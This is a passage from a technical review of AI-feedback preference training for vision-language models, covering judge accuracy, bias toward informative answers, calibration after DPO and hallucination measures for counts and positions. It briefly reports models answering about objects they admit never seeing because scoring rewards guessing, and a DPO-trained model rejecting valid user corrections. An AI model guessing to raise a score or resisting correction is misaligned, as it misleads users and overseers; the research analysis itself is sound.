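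Training neither corrects nor reinforces an error when the labels, on balance, favor neither the right answer nor the wrong one. The judge may accept both counts, so that the pair is dropped, or both responses may contain the same wrong count. Many of the failures in Khan and colleagues' scoring test would leave errors unchanged in this way, since equal scores produce no preference. Ties also slow training when the judge is otherwise usually right. Suppose a judge ties on 80 percent of pairs, prefers the right count on 15 percent and prefers the wrong one on 5 percent. It is right on three quarters of the pairs it doesn't tie on, but the first training step is only a tenth as large as with a perfect judge that never ties.

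When a judge chooses at random between a right and a wrong count, its labels have no effect on average, but they add noise. In a set of 100 such labels, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the judge favors the right count at least 55 times or at most 45 times. A student trained on a small number of similar pairs can therefore drift toward right or wrong counts by chance.

Training strengthens an error when the judge prefers it more often than not. Taking the majority of several votes from that judge makes the result less accurate. If a judge is right 45 percent of the time on a pair and its votes are independent, a majority of five votes is right only 41 percent of the time, whereas a judge that is right 55 percent of the time improves to 59 percent. Li and colleagues saw both effects on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 62.7 percent with seven votes instead of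 one, while Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by 1.7 points with five.

To show that a judge's labels reinforced miscounts, researchers would need to find that the wrong count became more likely relative to the right one after training. A flat counting score does not show this. Researchers would also need to trace the change to the labels, because ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a correct response less likely even when the judge chose it.

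### Why real training departs from the calculation

Realistic training runs stop before they multiply the odds of the right count by six trillion. In a short run, the size of the first step matters more than the optimum. If perfect labels would multiply the odds by 4, labels from a judge with 95 percent accuracy would multiply them by about 3.5, and labels from one with 55 percent accuracy by about 1.15. Labels from a judge with 45 percent accuracy would reduce the odds by about 13 percent. Weak judges therefore help or harm training less than the table suggests.

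**Most pairs get only one label.** The calculation assumes that the judge labels each pair many times, so its errors average out. With a single label, a student free to give any probabilities would keep moving toward whichever response the judge picked, right or wrong. In practice, errors average out only if the student learns something general from many similar pairs.

Responses usually differ in many ways, so a judge that counts well can still pick the response with the wrong count, for example because the other one invents a dog. The label is then wrong about the count. Suppose the count decides 10 percent of pairs, and differences unrelated to the count decide the rest. A judge that is right about counts 95 percent of the time then picks the response with the right count in only 54.5 percent of pairs, which has roughly the same effect as the 55 percent judge in the table. If the judge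 also favors detailed responses, and those contain more wrong counts, the figure could fall below 50 percent.

In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to reward models that give a whole text one verdict regardless of its length. Their concern is a good one for counting, because a single verdict dilutes the training signal from a wrong count. This dilution could also explain why better judges don't necessarily produce better counting. Building pairs that differ only in the count may teach counting more effectively than improving an already decent judge.

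**Errors are correlated.** A judge that is accurate on average can still make a model worse at some kinds of counting. Suppose a judge is right on 95 percent of preference pairs with small numbers but only 35 percent of pairs with crowds, and a quarter of the pairs show crowds. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent, yet training would correct small counts and reinforce errors about crowds. More data would not fix this, because the judge would err in the same direction on the new pairs. The risk is greatest when the judge and the student are the same model or close relatives, since both may give the same wrong count for the same pictures.

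### Does a judge's accuracy predict what the student learns?

None of the RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and HSA-DPO studies measured both a judge's accuracy on counts and positions separately and the student's change on the same errors. HSA-DPO comes closest. Its detector classified object errors much more reliably than relationship errors, and its student improved more on object existence than on contact between objects. This pattern would be expected if label accuracy affected what the student learned, but the detector's test was small and had no separate category for counts.

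Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence on judges' overall accuracy. They had six judges choose the best of eight answers to exam questions. Judges that scored higher on VL-RewardBench tended to choose better answers, with a correlation above 0.9 for both models that wrote the answers. When GPT-4o chose, one model's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent. However, choosing among a model's answers does not change the model, so these results don't show what it would learn from the same judges.

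The setup in *ClaimDiff-RL* could be used for the missing comparison between a judge's errors and those of the student it trains. The judge lists the differences between the student's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image and labels the type of error. The trained model beats Gemini 3 Pro on object counting and spatial relations, among other abilities. The comparison would also require the judge's accuracy on the same types of error, and results from a second student trained on less accurate labels.

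Researchers could also test the calculation directly by training student models on pairs that differ only in a count, with a known share of the labels flipped. To apply the results to a real judge, they would need to measure its accuracy fairly precisely. Distinguishing 55 percent accuracy from chance takes about 400 pairs, but VL-RewardBench has 60 for counting.

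## Preference for specific answers, and the confidence of the trained model

If a judge consistently favours a definite number over an admission of doubt, the student learns to give numbers whether or not it can count. Tests provide good evidence that judges favour fuller, more specific answers. It is much less clear that this preference makes students more confident in wrong counts, because few experiments measure confidence before and after preference training.

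### Judges often pick the more informative answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour informative answers, those that add facts, explanation or context to a minimal reply. They used VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 7,756 answer pairs with human preferences. They gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers without the image, and it marked the more informative one. In samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people agreed with over 90 percent of its choices.

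Zou and colleagues then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on the other pairs. They call the difference informativeness bias. The table gives results for MLLM-as-a-Judge, including results for BIRCH, their remedy for this bias.

| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer is more informative | Accuracy when it is less informative | The same with BIRCH | Overall accuracy | Overall with BIRCH |
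|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 46.2% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 63.1% |

People preferred the more informative answer in 68 percent of these pairs. A rule that always picked it would therefore beat GPT-4o's 66.5 percent without using the image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, and by about three points on VL-RewardBench.

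Length explains some of the bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59 to 45 points. The other three judges in this test still had gaps of 34 to 40 points.

Poor vision does not fully explain these errors either. When asked directly what is written at the top of the left page of an open book, GPT-4o placed the heading correctly, but when comparing answers, it preferred a long one that put the heading on the right page. Zou and colleagues say that this happens often but give no rate.

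The measure is based on the assumption that people who prefer a less informative answer do so because it is more accurate. They may sometimes just prefer a shorter one, so part of the gap could reflect a difference in taste.

BIRCH has the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into a reference answer, then compare the originals with it. This roughly doubles the time per judgment. The method helps a good deal, but GPT-4o still picks the worse answer in more than half of the pairs where the better one is less informative. The reference can also be wrong. For a chart showing 5,200 million likes, GPT-4o's reference repeated one answer's false figure of 5.2 million. Zou and colleagues did not train a student model on BIRCH's labels or report results for counts and positions separately.

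### Twenty-seven flags

People can also prefer specific answers. Zou and colleagues found many faulty human labels in the two benchmarks and corrected them before testing the judges. In one VL-RewardBench pair, the question is how many flags are visible. Answer A is that there are too many to count, and Answer B is 27. According to Zou and colleagues, the true number is clearly much higher than 27, so A is better.

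The figure showing this pair lists B as the human preference, but the end of its caption names A. That is probably a slip, since the caption presents the pair as a labelling error and gives reasons for preferring A. With B as the label, a judge that correctly picks A loses a point. Another faulty label ranks the false claim that there is a single track in the snow above the correct answer that there are many.

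The direction example, which asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag, is harder to interpret. Both answers are "left", but answer B, which has the human preference, also places the flag to the *right* of the car, which contradicts its conclusion. The caption misreports B as placing the flag to the left. Whichever side the flag is on, a student can't learn from the label which way to push the car, because both answers give the same direction. Training on the label would reward B's longer explanation, including the contradiction.

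### From preferring numbers to guessing

Training on the flag pair with DPO would make "27 flags" more likely and "too many to count" less likely. Over many pictures, the wrong numbers would vary, so the pushes towards particular numbers would partly cancel, while the push towards giving a number at all would add up.

Suppose a student expresses doubt on 60 percent of hard counting questions, gives the right number on 10 percent and a wrong number on 30 percent. The judge favours numbers over doubt but can't tell right numbers from wrong ones. If training multiplies the odds of giving a number by four, the student expresses doubt on 27 percent of questions, is right on 18 percent and wrong on 55 percent. Only a quarter of its numbers are right, the same share as before training. A benchmark that gives no credit for doubt would record an improvement from 10 to 18 percent.

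Text-only judges penalise doubt similarly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used Llama 3 to compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's win rate was 58.6 percent when neither model's answers expressed uncertainty, but 22.8 percent when its own answers did. The expressions of uncertainty did not change the content of the answers.

Scoring rules can also favour guessing in current models. *Seeking in Space* (2026) had models explore a scene before answering spatial questions. In 37.4 percent of its runs, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. It got the highest score without declining any questions, since declining an answerable question received no credit. GPT-6.1 Terra, by contrast, declined 84.1 percent of the unanswerable questions. These results don't show what role preference training played in either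 model.

### What calibration measures

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, define as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

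Here the $N$ answers fall into $M$ groups by confidence, and group $m$ has $N_m$ answers. Suppose a model answers 100 counting questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 42 of them right (70 percent). It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right (60 percent). The ECE is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0=0.12$.

After training, the model might answer 75 of 100 questions correctly instead of 66, but give every answer with 95 percent confidence. Its ECE would rise to 0.20 even though it counts better. The ECE would also be 0.20 if the model gave every answer with 55 percent confidence, so a higher ECE does not by itself mean that a model is overconfident.

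Researchers may measure confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, a percentage the model states, or the agreement between repeated answers. Preference training could change one of these measures without changing the others.

### Confidence before and after preference training

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *SAVOR*. They trained InternVL3-8B, a newer open model, with five preference-based methods and measured its stated confidence on POPE's adversarial questions. The third column shows the highest possible share of wrong answers, calculated from the F1 scores and the fact that the answer to half of POPE's questions is yes.

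| Training | POPE F1 | Highest possible share of wrong answers | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 21.8% | 0.175 |
| POVID | 86.5 | 15.6% | 0.216 |
| HALVA | 87.4 | 14.4% | 0.221 |
| mDPO | 87.9 | 13.8% | 0.236 |
| HA-DPO | 88.1 | 13.5% | 0.242 |
| RLHF-V | 88.7 | 12.7% | 0.258 |

All five methods reduced errors but raised expected calibration error (ECE). Ding and colleagues also tried two of the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, where errors again fell and ECE rose from 0.162 to 0.238 with one method and 0.251 with the other. They interpret the rise in ECE as growing overconfidence.

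However, overconfidence alone can't account for these figures. A model that is wrong on 12.7 percent of questions and assigns 100 percent confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.127, the most that overconfidence can produce at that error rate. If the scores describe the same answers, about half of the reported 0.258 would have to come from underconfidence.

The results on HallusionBench, a test with misleading images and questions, are also inconsistent. The untrained model got 43.6 percent of answers wrong. Dropping the tenth of its answers with the lowest confidence could lower that only to 37.3 percent, even if every dropped answer was wrong, but Ding and colleagues report 18.5 percent.

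The study also counts a missing confidence statement as 100 percent confidence. If preference training makes a model omit the statement more often, its measured confidence rises for that reason alone. The study is therefore weak evidence that preference training causes overconfidence. It also has no separate scores for counts or positions.

Evidence from text-only models is mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways and found that the model was well calibrated after imitating correct answers but less so after DPO. The rejected answers were random wrong labels or blanks, so the study did not test AI feedback. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the harm to calibration and that subsequent reinforcement learning from human feedback had little effect.

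Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning had a different effect on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which went from underconfident to overconfident. Its accuracy on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 63.6 to 74.1 percent, while its average confidence rose from 42.3 to 83.6 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.235 to 0.101, but the model can still be about ten points too confident before any preference training starts.

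Theory gives good reason to expect DPO to inflate confidence. Suppose a student is equally likely to answer "three" or "four", and a judge prefers "four" 60 percent of the time. A student that imitated the chosen responses would learn to say "four" 60 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of "four" by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, so the student says "four" 98 percent of the time. If the right answer is "three", training has turned a weak bias in the labels into near-certainty about a wrong count. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

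*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two related explanations from earlier research on text models. Reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct, and preference optimization can shift probability from other plausible answers to the preferred one.

### Wrong counts with high confidence

Vision-language models can give wrong counts with high confidence. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on tasks that included 1,000 counting questions and 1,000 on spatial relations. They describe a "calibration anomaly" in Qwen2-VL, which got only 28.8 percent of the counting questions right. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that models often give wrong numbers a probability above 90 percent. In its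 example, a picture shows three baseball players and the model answers "Four" with a probability of 92 percent.

Stated confidence can be just as misleading. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude for ranges that should contain the true count 95 percent of the time. In most conditions, fewer than 25 percent of the ranges contained it. The test had only 13 questions, repeated with different kinds of image damage, and the models are now old. Qwen2-VL did somewhat better in *CAPTURe* (2025). Its confidence tended to be lower when its counts of partly hidden objects were further off, but it could still be overconfident.

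*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) found that a text-based self-check was no better than chance at telling right from wrong answers to spatial questions by BLIP-2, an older model. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models decline spatial questions when the view is blocked or misleading. No model both declined more than 55 percent of these questions and made more than 55 percent of its refusals on them.

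None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so they don't show that preference training caused the overconfidence.

The closest result on a trained student comes from Li, Ji and colleagues (2024). In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, they used DPO to stop LLaVA-1.5 from giving in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. After training, it gave in about 5 percent of the time, down from about 95 percent. But when its first answer was wrong and the user supplied the right one, it accepted the correction only 2 percent of the time, down from 99 percent, even though the training data included examples of accepting corrections. These figures are averages over ten tasks, including counting and positional reasoning. The preference pairs were built to teach resistance to users, so ordinary AI feedback may not have this effect.

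### Preference training that teaches doubt

Preference training can also improve calibration if the pairs reward appropriate confidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, added noise to the objects that a question was about and lowered the target confidence as the noise increased. They first trained models to imitate these targets, then used preference pairs in which the chosen response gave the target confidence $c$ and the rejected one gave $100\%-c$.

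Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all four models on AMBER's attribute questions, which include number, and on its contact questions. For Qwen2-VL, it fell from 0.469 to 0.395 on attributes and from 0.442 to 0.400 on contact, so calibration was still poor. Running both training stages on the original AI-feedback data, without noise or confidence labels, brought no improvement in a test on POPE. Training with noise also teaches a model to be less confident about blurred objects, which may not carry over to a crowd that is sharp but hard to count.

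*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which worked with text alone, extended DPO with preference pairs designed to correct confidence. This lowered ECE on all six of its datasets and reduced the model's general performance only slightly.

Preference training can also teach models to decline to answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied three open models on questions that can't be answered from the image. They used imitation training, DPO and two related preference methods to increase refusals, and this training had a larger effect than instructions did. However, some trained models refused and still attempted an answer, as in "I can't tell how many flags there are, but there are 27." The questions covered missing context, false premises, subjective judgments and vague descriptions, but counting was not a separate category.

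Models may already have some of the information they need to decline. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that eight open models declined only 11.4 percent of unanswerable questions when asked them directly, but identified 78.0 percent as unanswerable when asked whether the image was sufficient to answer them. He and Chen suspect that instruction tuning and preference optimization reward answering too heavily, but they did not compare models before and after either stage.

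### Measuring fluency, confidence and accuracy together

A student could become more fluent and more confident while staying wrong, but each change needs separate evidence. The evidence for fluency is indirect. The result from the student trained on preference data without images suggests that DPO can teach a preferred style without teaching anything about the picture, but that experiment did not measure fluency. The evidence for rising confidence is theoretical or comes mostly from text models and questions about objects. The evidence that students stay wrong comes from small tests such as MMHal-Bench, where changes in counting were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. None of these experiments measures fluency, confidence and accuracy together on questions about counts or positions.

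Researchers could ask a student model the same 1,000 counting and 1,000 left-right questions before and after DPO on AI feedback. For each question, they would record the answer, any expression of doubt and the probability of each possible answer, summed over different wordings such as "4" and "four". Raters who can't see the image could then compare the fluency of the two versions' answers, with the numbers and directions hidden.

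The most informative questions would be those that both versions get wrong in the same way. Suppose 400 of the counting questions fit this description, and the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average change would then have a standard error of 1.25 points, small enough to detect a rise of five points.

To test whether the judge's preference for specific answers was responsible, the researchers could train a second student on the same responses after correcting the labels that favored a wrong number over an honest expression of doubt. If only the first student became more confident in its wrong counts, the faulty labels would be the likely cause.

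## How much of the fall in object hallucination comes from naming fewer objects

A judge that favours specific answers pushes the student to say more, but training against hallucination often pushes it to say less. If a student names fewer objects and most of those it drops are wrong, its hallucination rate falls even if it recognises objects no better. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Hansang Lee (2026) tested four public models trained from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and measured how much of their improvement the original model could match just by ending its descriptions sooner. For RLAIF-V, the original model could match 61 percent of the improvement on one set of photographs but only 20 percent on another.

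### Making the untrained model stop earlier

At each step of writing, a language model scores every possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. Lee had the models always pick the token with the highest score, and added a constant $b$ to the untrained model's end-of-text score. A description then ends at the first step $t$ where

$$\text{score}_t(\text{end}) + b \;\ge\; \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \text{score}_t(v).$$

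Suppose a model normally writes four sentences. The best continuing word scores 6 points higher than the end-of-text token after the first sentence, 4 points higher after the second, 1 point higher after the third, and much higher mid-sentence. With $b = 2$, the model stops after three sentences, and with $b = 5$ it stops after two. The remaining sentences are unchanged, so one run gives the result for every positive $b$.

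Lee raised $b$ until the untrained model's descriptions covered the same share of the real objects as the trained model's, then compared their hallucination rates. To avoid tuning $b$ to the images used for the comparison, Lee chose it on half of the 500 COCO photographs and compared the models on the other half. Lee did this for five random splits, swapping the roles of the two halves within each split.

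| 500 COCO photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | 14.39% | 3.39% |
| Coverage | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Distinct object types per description | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Words per description | 89.7 | 93.4 |

The raw gain in CHAIRi is 10.99 points before rounding. At RLAIF-V's coverage, the untrained model still had a CHAIRi 4.25 points higher, or about 7.6 percent. Lee calls the part of the gain that stopping reproduces the stopping share:

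$$\text{stopping share} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining gain}}{\text{raw gain}} = 1 - \frac{4.25}{10.99} \approx 0.61$$

The 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 74 percent.

RLAIF-V dropped invented objects at a higher rate than real ones. The share of distinct object types that were invented fell from 26.4 to 7.4 percent, which implies that an average description lost about 0.7 invented types and 0.4 real ones. Ending a description early has a similar effect because invented objects tend to come late. RLAIF-V also dropped more of the later real objects, leaving out 6 percent of the real object types in the first third of the untrained model's list and 36 percent of those in the last third.

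Researchers had already reduced hallucination by getting models to end their descriptions sooner. Ordinary training on long captions teaches a model not to stop before the caption does, even when it can't make out anything more in the image. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) removed the training that discourages stopping and kept only the part that teaches the model when to stop, without using a judge or preference pairs. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions shrank from 101 words to 76, its CHAIRi fell from 15.4 to 11.3 percent, and its coverage fell from 77.1 to 74.3 percent.

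### A real gain at equal coverage, but no clear gain in F1

The other three models in Lee's study learned from different kinds of preference data. CHAIR-DPO uses a reward based on CHAIR, CSR has the model score its own responses with help from CLIP, and HA-DPO uses rejected responses with hallucinations inserted. Lee repeated the comparison on 500 other COCO photographs.

| | Raw gain in CHAIRi, points | Gain at equal coverage (95% interval) | Stopping share | Gain at equal coverage, second set | Stopping share, second set |
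|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 (2.62 to 6.07) | 61% | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77% | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) | 61% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86% | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | Unstable | 1.09 (−0.39 to 3.06) | Unstable |

Three of the models therefore hallucinate less than LLaVA-1.5 even at equal coverage, although CSR's advantage is clear only on the second set. HA-DPO's raw gain is too small to divide this way.

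The shares depend heavily on the test. On AMBER's images, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.8 points, and stopping reproduced just 20 percent of its gain. Stopping reproduced 64 percent of CHAIR-DPO's gain and all of CSR's. Coverage on AMBER also fell when Alqahtani and colleagues reran HSA-DPO, but they did not compare the models at equal coverage.

Unlike a comparison at equal coverage, the F1 score penalises a model for lost coverage, because it combines coverage with precision, the share of named object types that are in the image. RLAIF-V has 68.4 percent coverage and 92.6 percent precision, giving an F1 of 78.7. The untrained model has 80.5 percent coverage and 73.6 percent precision, giving 76.9. The difference of 1.8 points has an interval from −0.01 to 4.0, and on the second set the difference was 0.5 points. None of the four models improved its F1 significantly on either set, and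 CSR's fell by 2.0 points on the second.

F1 weights omissions and invented objects roughly equally, which won't suit everyone. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred captions that covered more and others preferred more reliable ones. RLAIF-V's trade of coverage for reliability may be a good one for the second group.

RLAIF-V also seems to have learned to use the image to tell real objects from invented ones. Lee measured how training had changed the probability of each object word in LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions. RLAIF-V typically cut the probability of a real object to about a fifteenth of its former value, and that of an invented object to about a thousandth. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee replaced the image with an unrelated one. The other three models showed no such dependence on the image.

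### Longer descriptions with fewer objects

Shorter descriptions explain little of the fall in object hallucination. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the untrained model's, so a comparison at equal length would have attributed none of the fall to naming fewer objects. Matching the number of words reproduced only 14 percent of the fall for CHAIR-DPO and 22 percent for CSR.

Lee also tried to recover the missing objects by lowering the trained models' end-of-text scores to make the models write more. This recovered only 2 percent of RLAIF-V's lost coverage, 9 percent of CHAIR-DPO's and 4 percent of CSR's. At least 94 percent of the added object mentions were of types already in the description. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a description that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

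The stopping share therefore measures how much of the fall the untrained model can reproduce by stopping early, and Lee does not claim that training works by making models stop. Another way of making the model say less could give a different share. When Lee asked LLaVA-1.5 for a brief description, its CHAIRi was 11.5 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for early stopping at the same coverage, although the difference could be due to chance. All these results come from one base model and one way of choosing tokens, and the two sets of 500 photographs come from the same collection.

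### Omitting an object and answering a question

A model can't leave out a doubtful object when asked about it directly. In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, RLAIF-V was less accurate on such questions than the model without preference training, by 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points across the three versions of POPE. On the version with randomly chosen objects, it answered yes to 33.5 percent of the questions, down from 40.6 percent, though the correct answer was yes for half of them.

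Lee then used the same idea as in the stopping test, adding a constant to the untrained model's preference for "no" so that it answered yes as rarely as RLAIF-V. Its accuracy came within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's on every version of POPE, and the models gave the same answer to about 97 percent of the questions. Nearly all of the change on POPE therefore seems to be a general shift toward answering no. RLAIF-V separated real from invented objects better in descriptions, but this brought no visible benefit on direct questions.

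The gap between describing and answering can be larger in newer models. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods, using preference labels from a larger Qwen model. Ordinary DPO slightly improved its descriptions on AMBER, raising a combined score for coverage and CHAIRi from 76.5 to 77.7, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 83.9 to 71.8 percent. Other preference methods avoided most or all of this fall, with mDPO scoring 82.9 percent and two others scoring 85.4. Long and colleagues don't give separate scores for the questions about number or contact.

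Long and colleagues also designed a method that discourages a model from naming fewer objects. It gives each clause a reward of 1 for naming at least one new real object, −1 for any invented object and −0.1 for naming no object. Their results show that a model can learn to hallucinate less while describing more. On a list of 160 object types, CHAIRi fell from 11.8 to 9.4 percent while coverage rose from 50.5 to 69.6 percent.

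Even this improvement carried over only weakly to questions. The trained model answered 87.4 percent of AMBER's questions correctly when it first wrote a description of each image and used it to answer. The untrained model scored 86.9 percent with the same method and 83.9 percent without it, so writing descriptions accounted for 3 points of the gain and training for only half a point. The reward also checks only object names, so it would be the same for "three cups" and "four cups".

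Methods that change how a model chooses its words, without training it, have a similar problem. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on three older models. Lower hallucination rates usually came with lower coverage. On the MMStar benchmark's questions about fine visual detail, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model improved by more than one percent. The preference-trained models in Lee's study did not get significantly better or worse on MMStar as a whole.

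### Why counts and positions may not follow

None of these experiments shows directly what happened to counts and positions, so any conclusion about them from these results is an inference. Lee did not study errors in attributes or relations, and CHAIR does not score the numbers and positions in descriptions.

A model that mentions fewer objects after training can make fewer counting errors without counting more accurately. Suppose its descriptions of 100 photographs include 60 counts before training, 20 of them wrong, and 30 counts afterwards, 10 of them wrong. The number of errors has halved, but a third of the counts are still wrong.

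A model can also keep the object and drop the number, by writing "some cups" instead of "four cups". This removes a counting error without changing CHAIR or coverage, so a comparison at equal object coverage would not detect it. The model can make positions vaguer in the same way, by writing "near the laptop" instead of "to the right of the laptop".

Caution helps less with direct questions. A model that answers "no" more often to questions like "Are there four cups?" will reject more false numbers but also more true ones. If it is asked how many cups there are, or which side of the laptop they are on, no answer is more cautious than another, so it has to work out the answer or decline. A gain that comes from naming fewer objects therefore may not carry over to these questions. Training might still teach a model to leave out the numbers it is least sure of, which would make the numbers it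 does state more accurate without making it better at counting.

### A matched test for numbers and positions

Researchers could adapt Lee's comparison to find out. They would need photographs in which people have marked every object and no crowd is too dense to count. From each description, they would extract the numbers and left-right positions given for real objects. They would then calculate how many of the countable groups in the picture the description gives a number for, and what share of those numbers are wrong. They would do the same for positions.

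Stopping the untrained model early would be a poor control here, because a trained model may keep an object and drop only its number. It would be better to delete the numbers the untrained model was least confident about, turning "four cups" into "cups", until both models state equally many numbers. Confidence should help somewhat in choosing them. In Lee's tests on objects that only the untrained model had named, that model gave a real object a higher probability than an invented one in 68 to 69 percent of comparisons, though it is unknown whether this holds for numbers.

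If each model stated 1,000 numbers and a third of them were wrong, the difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of about two percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a fall of five or six points.

The researchers would also ask both models directly how many objects are in each group, including groups whose number the trained model had left out of its descriptions. If the trained model made fewer errors in its descriptions when both models stated equally many numbers, and also answered more of the direct questions correctly, it would have become better at counting. If only its descriptions improved, it would have become better at choosing when to give a number. If it did no better on either measure, its counting errors would have fallen because it stated fewer numbers.

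## Preference training with labels that check counts and positions

Better labels can teach a vision-language model to count only if its image encoder preserves enough information. If the encoder has lost the difference between three cups and four, even perfect labels can't restore it. In other cases, the language model may receive the information but fail to use it. Tests of the models' internals suggest that this happens with small counts and some positions.

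### Accuracy inside the model and in its answers

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared what a simple classifier could extract from a model's internal features with the answers the model gave. It used synthetic images with one to four objects for counting, and four relations (left, right, above and below) for position, so chance was 25 percent on both tasks.

Linear classifiers, or probes, were trained to predict the right answer from the average of each image's feature vectors. One probe used the output of the image encoder, and another used the output of the part connecting the encoder to the language model. The vision-language model itself answered multiple-choice questions.

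| Correct answers | Counting: encoder | Counting: connector | Counting: model's answers | Position: encoder | Position: connector | Position: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

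The information needed for counting reaches the language model, but the answers don't fully reflect it. A further probe on the language model's output did no better than the answers, so at least part of the problem arises before the model puts a number into words. Part of the gap between the earlier probes and the answers may exist because only the probes were trained on images of this kind. The largest count was four, so the test doesn't cover crowds.

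Chandhok and colleagues attribute the weak results on position to the encoder, but their method can't support that conclusion. Averaging the vectors discards their order, and therefore much of the information about where things are. It preserves information about counts better, because a fourth cup makes the average vector more cup-like wherever the cup is. The larger LLaVA-1.5 also answered 74 percent of the position questions correctly, while a language model without the image got 25.6 percent. The visual tokens must therefore contain more information about position than the probes found.

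### FGAIF: separate rewards for objects, attributes and relations

FGAIF (fine-grained AI feedback) checks relations separately and penalises each error where it occurs. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, had ChatGPT divide each part of a description into facts about existence, attributes and relations. LLaVA-1.5 then compared each fact with the image. These verdicts trained three reward models, one for each type of error, and the student trained on their scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At the end of part $j$ of a description, the student receives

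$$\text{reward}_j = -(w_o r_{o,j} + w_a r_{a,j} + w_r r_{r,j}),$$

where the $r$ terms are the reward models' scores for object, attribute and relation errors, and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. If a description puts the cups on the wrong side of the laptop and later invents a dog, it gets a penalty at each point. The dog can't hide the wrong position, as it can when a judge compares whole responses.

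| MMHal-Bench score, out of 6 | Questions | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA-RLHF 7B | FGAIF 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 12 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 3.58 |
| Attributes and counting | 24 | 1.25 | 2.42 | 3.21 |
| Spatial relations | 12 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.33 |
| All questions | 96 | 1.55 | 2.04 | 3.09 |

FGAIF's total grade on the spatial questions is 13 points higher than that of LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained on human preferences. The gap is roughly 1.3 standard errors, by the estimate used earlier for Bunny. This is encouraging, but a few lucky answers could produce it.

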